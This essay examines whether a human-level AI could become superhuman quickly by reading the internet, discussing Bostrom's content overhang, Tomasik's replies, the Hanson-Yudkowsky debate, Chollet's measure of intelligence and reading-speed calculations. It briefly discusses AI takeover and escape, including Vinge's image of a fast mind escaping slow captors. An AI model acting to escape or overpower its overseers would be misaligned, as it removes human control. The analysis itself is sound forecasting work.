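# Would Internet Access and Faster Learning Make a Human-Level AI Superhuman?

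## The claim and the terms it uses

Human-level AI usually means a system that does intellectual work about as well as a capable person, not counting any advantage in speed or number of copies. Researchers and forecasters have long argued about what would happen soon after someone builds one. In one common scenario, the developers connect the system to the internet. It reads the textbooks, journals, manuals and program code there far faster than any person can, and within days or weeks it is superhuman, meaning better than the best people.

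The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a version of this claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the stock of human writing that such a system could quickly absorb a content overhang. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, emailed academics a short questionnaire about AI that included a related question, and published the replies for LessWrong, a community blog. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the last version of the questionnaire. In it, Kruel asked how likely an AI with roughly professional competence at general reasoning, including science, mathematics, engineering and programming, would be to "self-modify its way up to vastly superhuman capabilities" within hours, within days, or in less than five years. An earlier version also gave the AI a very fast internet connection. Rewriting its own program is different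 from reading a great deal, though, and much of the dispute is about whether reading alone would be enough to make an AI superhuman.

Kruel's final wording also allowed for an AI that is better than people at some things, "perhaps unevenly". This is sensible because a real system may surpass people at one kind of work years before it matches them at another, so "human-level" describes a rough range and probably can't be tied to a single date.

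### The opposing claim

People who reject the scenario can accept nearly all of its first half. They can agree that the AI would read quickly, remember what it read and end up better informed than anyone alive. Their objection runs in three steps:

1. Reading and faster learning expand a mind's knowledge, that is, the facts, concepts and methods that it already holds or can look up.
2. Knowledge is not intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to solve new problems and to learn new skills from little experience, and a mind can become much better informed without getting any better at either.
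3. So a real gain in capability needs redesign: a change to the AI's program, training method, weights (the numbers inside a neural network that store what it learned in training) or chips. Redesign is engineering work. Someone has to test the new version and debug it, and that takes time however quickly the designer thinks.

The claim is about how, and how quickly, AI would become superhuman. Someone who accepts it can still expect superhuman AI to arrive eventually.

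The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence. A forecaster who judges a mind by how much it gets done will say that a well-informed engineer is already more capable than an ignorant one, and won't much care whether the difference counts as "intelligence". The first step also assumes that reading doesn't change how the reader thinks. This is a factual question that no definition can settle, and the answer could vary from reader to reader. On the third step, even someone who accepts that redesign is necessary can ask why it should be slow when the designer is itself a fast machine.

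### Better in what respect?

"Superhuman" covers several kinds of advantage. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter in which Bostrom distinguishes them, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

In the guide's summary, Bostrom's speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it. His quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. He compares this to the gap between other animals and humans, or between humans with and without a particular cognitive capacity. His collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel.

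Breadth of knowledge is a more useful third category for the dispute about reading. A large organisation has breadth because its members know different things, and a single AI could have it by reading everything they have read. Whether reading the internet makes an AI superhuman depends a good deal on whether "superhuman" refers to speed, breadth or quality.

The first advantage to consider is speed. If a lawyer needs sixteen working hours to go through a long contract, a mind of the same quality running 100 times faster would finish in about ten minutes, finding the same problems and missing the same ones. This advantage comes from hardware, so an AI that lacks it won't gain it by connecting to the internet and reading. Bostrom's case for fast digital minds, as the guide reports it, starts from components about ten million times faster than neurons.

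The forecaster's case is much stronger for breadth of knowledge. A patient may have a disease described in a handful of case reports scattered across several specialties and languages. No physician has read the literature in all of those fields and languages. An AI that has read it, or can search it well, may recognise the disease when every doctor in the hospital would miss it. In cases like this, reading can produce superhuman performance, and it could do so within the days or weeks of the scenario.

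The two sides disagree about quality. An unproved mathematical conjecture illustrates the disagreement. The published literature contains no proof, and the specialists who know that literature best have tried and failed to find one. An AI that reads the same papers reaches the point where those specialists already are. It needs a new idea to get further, and the sceptic holds that reading does not supply the ability to have one. But the missing idea may lie in combining results from two distant fields that no one person has studied together. In that case, breadth would produce a result that people usually credit to quality. How much the sceptic has to concede depends partly on how often hard problems are of this kind, which is an empirical question.

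The three advantages also differ in how easily they can be measured. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact online. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a given factor. The meaning of a forecast that an AI will be "a thousand times smarter" is therefore fairly clear if it refers to speed, but very uncertain otherwise.

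The range of tasks a system can do also matters. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?* recommends a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google, which has six levels of performance: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones. A chess program is superhuman but narrow, since it only plays chess. Calling a general system superhuman, as in this scenario, is a far more demanding claim.

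According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they share the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different tasks at first. For example, a very fast mind of human quality could work on AI design and in time build a mind of higher quality. A sceptic can accept this but argue that the improvement would come through redesign, so the time it takes would depend on how long design, testing and debugging take.

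### How a present-day model takes in information

The scenario dates from a time when nobody knew what a machine that reads with understanding would look like. The nearest thing today is the language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. It can take in information through training, through its context window or by looking things up.

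Training stores information in the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Over a great many adjustments, the weights come to hold vocabulary, facts and methods, spread over many numbers. Later stages adjust the same weights for other purposes. Reasoning training, for instance, rewards the model for reaching correct answers through long chains of steps. What the model learns in training remains in the weights after a task ends, and in every copy of the model, until further training alters it. Training is slow and expensive. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developers normally hold the weights fixed while people use the finished model.

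The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. If a user pastes in a contract or a technical manual, the model can use it in its answers immediately. Because this does not change the model's weights, the model retains nothing of the document after the session ends.

Looking things up means using web access or a similar tool. The model writes a search query, a separate program runs the search, and the results go into the context window, where the model can use them like any other text. This gives the model material that did not exist when its training ended. Like a pasted document, the results don't change the model's network, and they are lost when the session ends. Developers can work around the loss by having software save notes to a file and load them into a later session, but this doesn't change the network either.

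So only training makes a lasting change to the model itself. "It reads the internet" could describe any of these processes, but the sceptic's argument is stronger against some than others. It looks strongest against web access, since adding a search tool doesn't change the model's weights. Even then, better information may improve the model's answers a great deal.

The argument is weaker against training, because training on more text changes the weights, which the model uses to produce its answers. This makes the contrast between redesigning a system and giving it more to read less clear. Pretraining is reading, in a sense, and it is also how a language model gets whatever ability it has to solve problems. An important empirical question for the dispute is whether much more text would add only facts or also improve the model's handling of problems that the text does not cover. The scenario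 also has a timing problem. Developers pretrain their models on much of the public web, so a model of this kind would have done a good part of its reading before it reached human level.

### Why forecasters care

If reading is enough, the step from human level to far beyond it could take days or weeks, since the material already exists and the machine only has to read it. If the step requires redesigning the machine, the engineering might take years or decades, or much less if AI systems come to do most of it.

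Forecasters usually discuss this as part of takeoff. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates takeoff with an imaginary extension of the IQ scale, on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. In a slow takeoff, AI climbs such a scale very gradually, while in a fast one, its progress reaches a critical mass somewhere around human level and then accelerates rapidly and unpredictably. The claim about reading describes one mechanism that could speed up AI's progress beyond 100.

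The length of that period affects who can influence the outcome. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* contrasts a hard takeoff, in which a single computer or group of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, with a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms society as a whole more continuously. Tomasik treats the difference as a matter of degree and thinks a soft takeoff is more likely. For practical purposes, he prefers to ask who will control the technology. If a few developers will control it, people who want to influence the result should focus on those developers and whoever directs them. If society at large will shape it as it matures, governance and social dynamics matter much more.

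Tomasik also points out that "slow" can refer to calendar time or to subjective time, which is counted in a mind's own steps of thought. A mind running 100 times faster than a person lives through 100 subjective days in one calendar day, so AI research could become very slow in subjective years and still look extremely fast to people. He considers this difference in speed a stronger argument for an intelligence explosion than the idea that machines will improve themselves at a rate proportional to their intelligence. Because the argument is about speed, it would also apply to an AI that had never been online.

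### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

No single method covers the whole dispute. The available evidence is of several kinds, and each can settle a different part of it:

- Conceptual argument can establish whether "more knowledge does not mean more intelligence" follows from the meaning of the words or depends on facts about particular minds. It cannot supply a rate of progress.
- Calculation can put limits on how much a faster reader gains, given the amount of text that exists and the speed at which a machine can obtain it. What the reader is able to do afterwards lies outside the sum.
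- Studies of people show what extra information does for minds that are human-level by definition. They can reveal whether judgement improves along with knowledge, although a result about human memory and attention may not carry over to machines.
- Experiments on AI models come closest to the scenario. Running the same model with and without web access isolates the effect of looking things up, and training experiments can test whether added text improves reasoning or only recall. The models in them are the ones that exist, which may differ from the AI that forecasters have in mind.
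- Records of engineering work can show how long it takes to design, test and debug a new AI system, and which parts of the job speed up when machines do more of it.
- Growth models turn assumptions about these quantities into calendar time, so they can show which assumptions a forecast of days or decades requires. Expert surveys record how likely specialists think such outcomes are, which is useful to know but is evidence of opinion.

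## Arguments over whether more knowledge makes a mind more intelligent

Bostrom makes a detailed case for a rapid gain from reading in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He describes an AI's improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Nobody has units for either, so their ratio can't produce a forecast. But it shows that a system could improve quickly with modest effort if some way of improving it were very easy.

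Bostrom suggests that reading could be one easy way to improve an AI. He separates a system's core algorithms from its content, which includes stored facts and libraries of specialised skills, though he admits that the line between them is blurred in many systems. Better algorithms may be hard to find, but content could be easy to acquire because people have already written it. A system can get better at solving problems by knowing more as well as by being cleverer.

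Bostrom's example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington research program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. He imagines a much later successor that reads about as fast as TextRunner but with the understanding of a ten-year-old child. It thinks faster than an adult and has a better memory, but it knows far less. Perhaps these differences cancel out, making it roughly human-equivalent at solving problems in general. It then spends a few weeks reading everything in the Library of Congress. Now it knows more than any person and still thinks much faster, and Bostrom calls it at least weakly superintelligent.

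The example depends heavily on where the AI starts. Its speed and memory are superhuman from the beginning. Only its ignorance keeps its overall performance at the human level, and reading removes that ignorance. An AI that does professional work as well as a capable person must already know most of what the professional knows, so it has much less left to learn. Bostrom also requires that the AI reached human level without access to the material, or without being able to digest it, and that it has enough memory to keep what it reads.

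The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton have both added to the argument that digital minds can share knowledge by copying it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every student has to learn it afresh. Identical copies of a digital network can each study something different and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others learned. Pooling works well when the copies began as the same network. Two networks trained separately will usually store the same fact in different arrangements of weights, and simply averaging those weights would damage both.

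Copying an AI speeds up its reading and spreads the results, which gives it a large advantage in breadth. If one copy found a better method of reasoning, copying would spread that too. But a copy has to find the method first, so anyone who argues from copying still has to explain why reading, or whatever else the copies are doing, would produce better reasoning.

### Whether the reading would already have happened

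Tomasik replies to Bostrom that humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet, and in fact wrote it. He argues that if that much knowledge were enough for the kind of superintelligence that could take over the world, humanity would already have it. He thinks that reading material no person has read, such as automatically generated text and long streams of numerical data, would yield few insights without more sophisticated data mining. He expects people to be doing that mining well before an AI learns to read.

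The reply works against the claim that reading would make an AI more capable than everyone put together. It works less well against Bostrom's weaker claim, which compares the AI with a single person. Humanity's knowledge is spread over billions of people, and a single reader could combine pieces of it that no one person has, as with the rare disease. But Bostrom's human baseline is an adult with the information sources and technology available in a developed country, so only the AI's advantage over someone with a search engine counts.

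Tomasik also replies that developers would give AIs the internet well before they could read like a ten-year-old. Bostrom concedes that reading at that level probably requires solving the whole problem of general AI. But an AI with a ten-year-old's comprehension would presumably have had a predecessor with a six-year-old's, and Tomasik sees no reason its developers wouldn't have given that one the internet. Before that, they could have given a still weaker reader a version of the internet processed to be easier for a machine. The sequence goes back to TextRunner, which was already reading web pages in bulk. Companies also have a commercial reason not to wait, since even a modest improvement can win customers.

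Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised the same objection and extended it to hardware. They argued that developers will use any source of improvement they can get, so they will probably have started using any that doesn't require human-level ability before they reach that level. They also pointed out that an overhang can be used only once, so after the AI has read the library, it has to improve in some other way.

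One defender of Bostrom replied that the order of events doesn't matter. If an AI gains speed, memory and knowledge first, it will be far ahead of people on the day its quality of thought reaches the human level. This seems right, but it leaves out the part of the scenario that made reading important, which was a burst of reading after that day that would carry the AI further. The AI would instead already be superhuman, partly because of what it had read.

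The timing objection is incomplete, though, because a weak reader can go through a text without learning much from it. A six-year-old who reads every page of a physics textbook will learn far more from rereading it at eighteen. So part of the overhang may remain after the first reading, and a better AI could reread the same text and understand what its predecessors missed. Bostrom's condition about being unable to digest the material covers this case. But if developers improve the AI in small steps and let it reread the text after each one, the gains will also come in small steps. In the language models that developers have since built, bulk reading came long before professional-level ability, which fits the objection.

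### Whether understanding could switch on suddenly

A defender of the overhang therefore needs to explain why reading would improve the AI's abilities all at once. Bostrom offers two possibilities. The whole field might lack a single insight, and finding it might take the AI from well below human level to well above it. Or a system might have two parts, one that uses specialised techniques for particular kinds of problem and one that reasons generally. The system would use the specialised part as long as it gave better answers, so improvements to the general part would have no visible effect until its answers became better.

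Suppose a system's specialised part solves 60 per cent of some set of problems, while developers raise its general part from 20 per cent to 30, 40 and 50. The system's score stays at 60 throughout. When the general part reaches 70, the system's score rises to 70, which would surprise observers who had seen only the overall score. But the score rises only as fast as the general part had been improving all along, so the system's rate of progress changes suddenly without a jump to a much higher level. Tomasik adds that the developers would hardly be surprised, because people who build AI systems constantly measure the performance of their parts.

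A better defence might start from long chains of reasoning. Suppose a reader must follow ten steps to understand a proof, and has the same independent chance of following each one. If that chance is 80 per cent, it follows the whole proof about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step this rises to 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 90 per cent. A fairly small improvement thus lets the reader understand most of a literature that was largely beyond it before. These numbers are only illustrative, but gradual improvement could in this way make a large body of text useful within a short time.

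Even this mechanism would spread the gain over time. News reports, recipes and simple manuals require fewer steps than proofs, so the reader would have absorbed them earlier, leaving the most demanding texts. Tomasik also doubts that general intelligence needs all its components in place before any of it works. Evolution has difficulty producing such systems, which suggests to him that human intelligence grew gradually. He expects developers to build useful partial versions and fill the gaps with human help and narrower programs.

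He sees little precedent for a single decisive insight. Neural networks arrived in stages over decades, and he thinks that even the most important advances in machine learning may have cut error rates by only about half. This historical evidence can't rule out an exception. A project might also deliberately keep its AI off the internet, perhaps for safety, and connect it only later. In that unusual case, a large content overhang could exist at human level without any sudden change in understanding.

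### Content against architecture

An older argument among AI researchers is about how much a system's knowledge matters compared with how it works. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules for searching. He concluded from this that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought a program with enough common sense could ask good questions, read, and go on learning by itself. So he started Cyc, a long project in which people wrote everyday knowledge by hand in a form a computer could use.

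The economist Robin Hanson defended this view in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that began on a blog in 2008. The debate was about "foom", a rapid rise in one AI's intelligence as it improves itself. Hanson thought that if content was the bottleneck, a foom driven by better architecture (a system's overall design) was less likely. Tomasik quotes a later post in which Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, said he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He thought that success in most large systems depended far more on the details, and that an AI that was much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

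Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's time. In his view, Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the useless options when they search for a solution. He argued that it is much better for a system to be able to generate particular facts from general principles than to be told a great many facts, and that typing a sentence into a database doesn't supply the machinery a person uses to understand it. Since he described insight as a kind of knowledge, both sides agreed that Eurisko lacked knowledge, but they disagreed about whether people could supply it as a long list of statements.

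A later reviewer of the predictions made in this debate gave Hanson a small lead overall, but thought the result could range from about even to a clear win for him, depending on how the topics are weighted. Hanson did best on computing power, because so much of the progress in AI since 2008 has come from running existing methods on far more hardware. The reviewer found some questions hard to judge, including whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones, and readers disputed several of the other verdicts. So the review doesn't settle whether content or architecture matters more.

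Language models don't fit either side's view neatly. They depend on an enormous amount of human content, much as Lenat would have expected, but they learn it from ordinary text instead of having people enter it by hand. Their basic design is general, which fits Yudkowsky's preference for general methods, but it does little without the content. Tomasik, writing before most of this happened, reported that in his own machine learning work the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. He gave the example of Google's search engine, which benefited from having so many users that even obscure queries and spelling mistakes appeared in its logs.

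The content view supports both sides of the dispute about reading. If knowing more makes a system learn faster, then reading could improve the learner, which the sceptic denies. But the view also implies that ability consists of a vast number of details, which a system can absorb quickly only if somebody has already written them down. Somebody has to collect the unrecorded details, and can do so only as fast as the work itself proceeds.

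### Intelligence as efficient learning

The sceptic's second step is that a mind can become much better informed without becoming more intelligent. Whether this is true depends partly on what intelligence means, and the AI researcher François Chollet's definition closely fits the sceptic's position. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test cases differ from the practice cases.

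These allowances are needed because developers can use unlimited practice data, or unlimited built-in knowledge, to bring a program to almost any level of skill at a particular task without making it able to handle anything new. Chollet regards skill as the output of intelligence. In his view, a finished program that plays one game well has skill but no intelligence, and the intelligence belongs to the process that learned the game and produced the program.

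For a single task, his measure has roughly this form, leaving out a weight for how much the evaluator values the task:

contribution to intelligence = expected value of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages over many tasks and over the different courses of practice that a learner might go through. It also uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce something. The terms mean the following:

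- *Skill* is the level of performance that the learner reaches on the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the learner can't get from what it started with and the simplest program that handles the practice cases. It is zero if those are enough for the test.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that is already present in the learner before practice begins.
- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the learner receives during practice. Repeating what it has already absorbed adds nothing.

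Chollet describes two learners that reach the same skill by the end of a 100-step course. The fast learner picks up what it needs in the first ten steps, so only those count as its experience, even if it completes the rest. The slow learner needs all 100, so they all count. The table illustrates the effect with invented values, assuming that both learners have a skill of 1 and that each counted step adds 0.01 to experience. The third row shows the slow learner after it has read a large set of solved examples that closely resemble the test.

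| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10 steps) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Slow (100 steps) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Slow, after reading solved examples (5 steps) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

All three would get the same mark on an ordinary test. On this measure, the fast learner scores about five and a half times as high as the slow one because it gained the same skill from much less information. After its reading, the slow learner's score on this task falls by almost three quarters, because it starts with most of the solution and has little left to learn. Someone watching it work might still easily conclude that it had become brilliant, since it now needs only five steps of practice.

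Chollet's measure divides by prior knowledge, so reading that supplies answers could not have raised the result, and the result is therefore not a discovery about reading. He wants a definition that researchers can use to build tests, such as ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles that grew out of this work. He doesn't claim that his is the one true definition or that everyone should adopt it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

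In his framework, the material a system learns from also matters. A better course of study lets a system show more of the intelligence it has, because it reaches a higher level of skill from the same starting point. The internet could therefore be valuable to an AI as a source of better lessons, even if the AI's underlying ability to learn stayed the same.

### Intelligence as success at goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed a rival definition, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, however it acquired that ability. If an AI reads the whole chemistry literature and can then achieve many laboratory goals it used to fail at, it has become more intelligent in this sense, even if it learns no faster than before.

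Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence may or may not support a forecaster who expects a rapid gain from reading, depending on the range of environments it covers. Their formal version adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program could describe, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Nearly all of these environments have nothing to do with Earth. Facts about solvents or contract law would help in very few of them, so an AI that had read the internet might score hardly any higher. To count that AI's new usefulness, a forecaster has to restrict the definition to goals that people care about.

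Chollet objects to the universal scale for a related reason. No method of learning beats every other on all possible problems, so a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and he thinks human tasks are the only range that researchers can now assess meaningfully. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, since a very fit person can run, swim and climb but would be helpless on the surface of Venus.

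If the tasks are the ones people do, Legg and Hutter's definition tests whether the AI achieves more after reading. Chollet's tests whether it needs less practice than before to reach a fixed level at tasks it has not seen. An AI could easily improve by the first test and stay the same by the second, which probably explains much of the disagreement in the original dispute.

### Concepts as tools for thinking

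Some of the things a mind learns make it better at learning. Reading can therefore improve the ability to learn as well as raise achievement, so the two sides aren't just using "intelligence" to mean different things, as a sceptic might conclude.

A farmer who tries a new fertiliser in a wet year and gets a good harvest has learned almost nothing about the fertiliser, because the rain may explain the harvest. If he knows to run a controlled comparison, treating half of each field and leaving the other half alone, he can learn a lot in a single season. His brain is the same and he gets no more seasons of experience than his neighbours, but he learns more from each one, and he can use the same method to test animal feed or a headache cure. The controlled comparison is knowledge in the ordinary sense, since he could read about it in an afternoon, but it also makes him more efficient at turning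 experience into skill, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

Algebra works in a similar way. Someone who has learned to write a letter for an unknown quantity can solve new puzzles about ages, mixtures and water tanks, even though the puzzles look unrelated. Suppose, with the table's invented numbers, that the slow learner studies a general method like this and reads no solved examples. The method contains only a little of the solution to any particular task, so priors rise from 0.1 to 0.15 and generalisation difficulty drops slightly, to 0.45. If the learner now needs 35 steps of practice instead of 100, its score is 0.45 ÷ (0.15 + 0.35), or 0.9, which is twice what it was. Reading can therefore raise the score even on a measure designed to factor out knowledge, if the reading supplies methods that carry over to other problems.

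Chollet comes close to conceding this in a footnote. He separates knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, from assumptions about how to learn, which he counts as part of intelligence. But he calls the distinction subjective, because knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills. His example is the human ability to navigate in two dimensions, which can be seen either as a fact about space that evolution has built in or as a specialised method of learning.

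The same paper gives a small example of how remembering apparently useless detail can help with new cases. A program receives two labeled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. The rule fails on a third point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. Chollet connects this with education, in which children learn much that is useless to them at the time but prepares them for later situations.

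Knowledge and thinking are also hard to separate for a more basic reason. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that would choose its actions optimally if it had unlimited computing power. With that power, it could work out any consequence of its observations when it needed to, and would gain nothing from having the methods of algebra in memory. Real minds can't do this. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that dealing with limited time and memory is critical to intelligence. If so, a stored concept contributes to intelligence, because it saves a limited mind from a search it could not have completed.

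Kaj Sotala, who has examined what research on human expertise implies for AI, stresses that experts rely on learned mental representations. A strong chess player sees a familiar attack where a beginner sees a dozen separate pieces, and so can consider good moves without going through the bad ones. Much of what looks like superior thinking comes from knowing the right patterns. But people usually learn these patterns through long practice with feedback, and they do not become chess masters by reading alone. The patterns also tend to be useful only within their field, so a chess player's are little help with a medical diagnosis. An AI that reads about every profession might quickly learn each one's facts and explicit methods but still lack many of the patterns its practitioners use.

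Tomasik gives the historical version of the argument from concepts. People have learned writing, advanced mathematics and programming without any genetic change, so much of what modern people can do must come from learning. But he adds that human culture developed these tools by slow trial and error over thousands of years, and that an average person raised in isolation could not have come up with general relativity in a lifetime. He expects that an average human-level AI working alone could not have either.

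This history makes it hard to maintain that knowledge never adds to intelligence, but it supports a sudden gain after human level less than it may seem to. An AI that matches a competent engineer already knows algebra, statistics and how to run a controlled experiment, because the engineer does. The most powerful general concepts helped it reach human level, and it can't gain them a second time. Hanson similarly observes, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that students get smarter as they learn, and learn how to learn, but that schools teach the most valuable concepts first and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off.

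The AI's advantage would have to come from the many concepts that a capable person has no time to learn. Few people master the working methods of even three or four technical fields. An AI that knew the methods of every field could try each on a problem where a specialist would try only the familiar ones. It is unclear how much this would add, because the methods of different fields overlap, many are useful only in their own field, and having more methods makes it harder to choose the right one.

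The distinction between knowledge and intelligence is therefore one of degree, and depends on how widely a piece of knowledge applies. The boiling point of a solvent helps with problems that involve that solvent, while a general method such as algebra helps a mind learn tasks that the source of the method did not cover. Most knowledge lies somewhere between the two. A sceptic cannot rule out by definition that reading raises intelligence, but can still argue that most of what a human-level AI has left to read is closer to the boiling point than to algebra, and would make it better informed without helping it much on unfamiliar problems. Researchers can test this claim by giving a system more to read and then setting it problems that the reading does not cover.

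## Calculations of what faster thinking and reading can gain

English Wikipedia contains about 5 billion words in roughly 7 million articles. An adult silently reads about 240 words of English a minute, so reading it all would take one person about 40 years without sleeping, or about 120 years at eight hours a day.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English averages about four tokens for every three words, so the encyclopedia comes to about 6.7 billion tokens. If one copy of a model reads 10,000 tokens a second, it finishes in about eight days, about 1,900 times as fast as the person. That speed is an assumption, since real speeds vary widely with the model's size and the chips it runs on. If 1,000 copies each read a different part, they finish in about 11 minutes.

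These figures leave out any time for thinking about the text. A model can take in many tokens at once, but it writes them one at a time, and it does its step-by-step reasoning by writing. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second and makes one token of notes for every ten it reads. Writing the notes would take one copy another 77 days. Splitting the work, 1,000 copies would still finish both the reading and the notes in about two hours, so time alone is no obstacle to reading an encyclopedia with some care.

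### What the copies keep

Reading text in its context window doesn't change a model's weights, so of what it reads, the model keeps only the text that fits in the window. If the window holds a million tokens, Wikipedia would fill it about 6,700 times. A single copy reading straight through would have to drop early articles to make room for later ones, and after eight days it would have only about 1/6,700 of the encyclopedia in view.

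More copies solve only part of this problem. With 6,700 copies, every article could be in some copy's window, but each copy would have only its own share. This matters because one of the better arguments for reading is that a single reader might combine results from two distant fields. Suppose the developers want every part of Wikipedia compared with every other part. Cutting it into blocks of half a window gives about 13,300 blocks and 89 million pairs. At 100 seconds a pair, this would take one copy about 280 years and 1,000 copies over three months. Comparing every combination of three blocks, each a third of a window, would take 1,000 copies about 4,000 years.

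Nobody would work this way, because a search tool can pick out pairs that look promising. But a person or the model has to suspect a connection before searching for it, and reading speed helps much more with checking that suspicion than with forming it.

Training would make the model retain the text, but Wikipedia is already a standard part of pretraining data. If a human-level AI were built like today's models, spending eight days rereading Wikipedia would mostly help it check details.

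### Whether a faster mind is a better one

An AI might think faster as well as read faster. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considered what faster thinking would achieve by itself. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge clearly expected that it would still think like a dog afterward.

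Vinge called a mind equivalent to a person's but faster "weak superhumanity", and something beyond that "strong superhumanity". The weak kind could still be dangerous. He imagined a person locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of subjective time, which is only a minute or two outside.

The dog is a rather unfair comparison for a human-level AI. The AI can learn roughly what a capable person can, so given enough time it could get much further than a dog, which can't form the concepts it would need.

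*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) offers a closer comparison. A person who cannot understand linear algebra, but who is immortal and never gets bored, could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by following written rules by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would contain correct work in linear algebra, but the person would still not understand any of it. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to carry out any computation is different from having useful ways of representing every problem. He thinks people probably lack these for some problems too, so a mind of human quality could be stuck on some problems however fast it ran.

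It is hard to say how many problems are like this. Yudkowsky admits that all the future technologies people can now imagine seem understandable with human abilities. He doesn't take this as strong evidence, and people would naturally have trouble imagining the exceptions. If there are few exceptions, speed alone could greatly increase what an AI can do.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. One could happen without the other. If a virtual world and everyone in it ran faster by the same factor, the inhabitants would notice nothing, except that the outside world, if they could see it, would seem to have slowed down.

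Hutter then asks what happens if only one side speeds up, and the two cases correspond closely to internet access and faster thinking:

- **Only the environment speeds up.** The mind receives more information for each decision it makes, so its decisions become better informed. Hutter's extreme case is instant access to all information, which he compares to a much faster internet. He expects a limit to the gain, because a mind with limited computing power can usefully process, or even search through, only so much.
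- **Only the mind speeds up.** It has more time to think about each observation, and should make better decisions for that reason. But from its own point of view information now arrives more slowly. Hutter thinks there may be a limit here too, though he is less sure of it, because a fixed amount of information may support only so many conclusions.

An AI that gained both advantages would avoid some of the difficulty, because it would have more to think about and more time to think. It would still have to wait for any information that the internet did not contain.

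Hutter doesn't claim that speed and intelligence are completely separate. Many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing time. In noughts and crosses, extra time soon stops helping, because a simple program can play perfectly. In chess, nobody has enough computing power to reach perfect play, and a program that examines more positions before it must move will usually choose a better one. To an opponent with the same time limit, the faster program looks like a better player. So extra speed can improve the quality of answers when there is a deadline and further search helps, although the size of the improvement depends on the task.

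### What the extra time is worth

Tomasik considers an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, which would give it about 27 subjective years in one calendar day. If its usefulness increased in proportion to its speed, he says, it could do the work of 10,000 engineers. He expects far more than 10,000 people to be working on AI by then, so one AI would not do more work than the whole field. With enough hardware, however, its owners could copy it until the copies together had much more thinking time than all the human experts.

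Tomasik's comparison treats an hour of thinking as the same resource whether one mind does it or many minds share it. Yudkowsky disagrees because some work has to happen in order. He calls the number of steps that must happen in sequence "serial causal depth", and quotes the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Suppose a project has 20 stages that each take one person a year of thought, and nobody can begin a stage before the previous one ends. If the work within a stage can't be divided, 10,000 engineers still need 20 years, while one engineer thinking 10,000 times faster needs about 18 hours.

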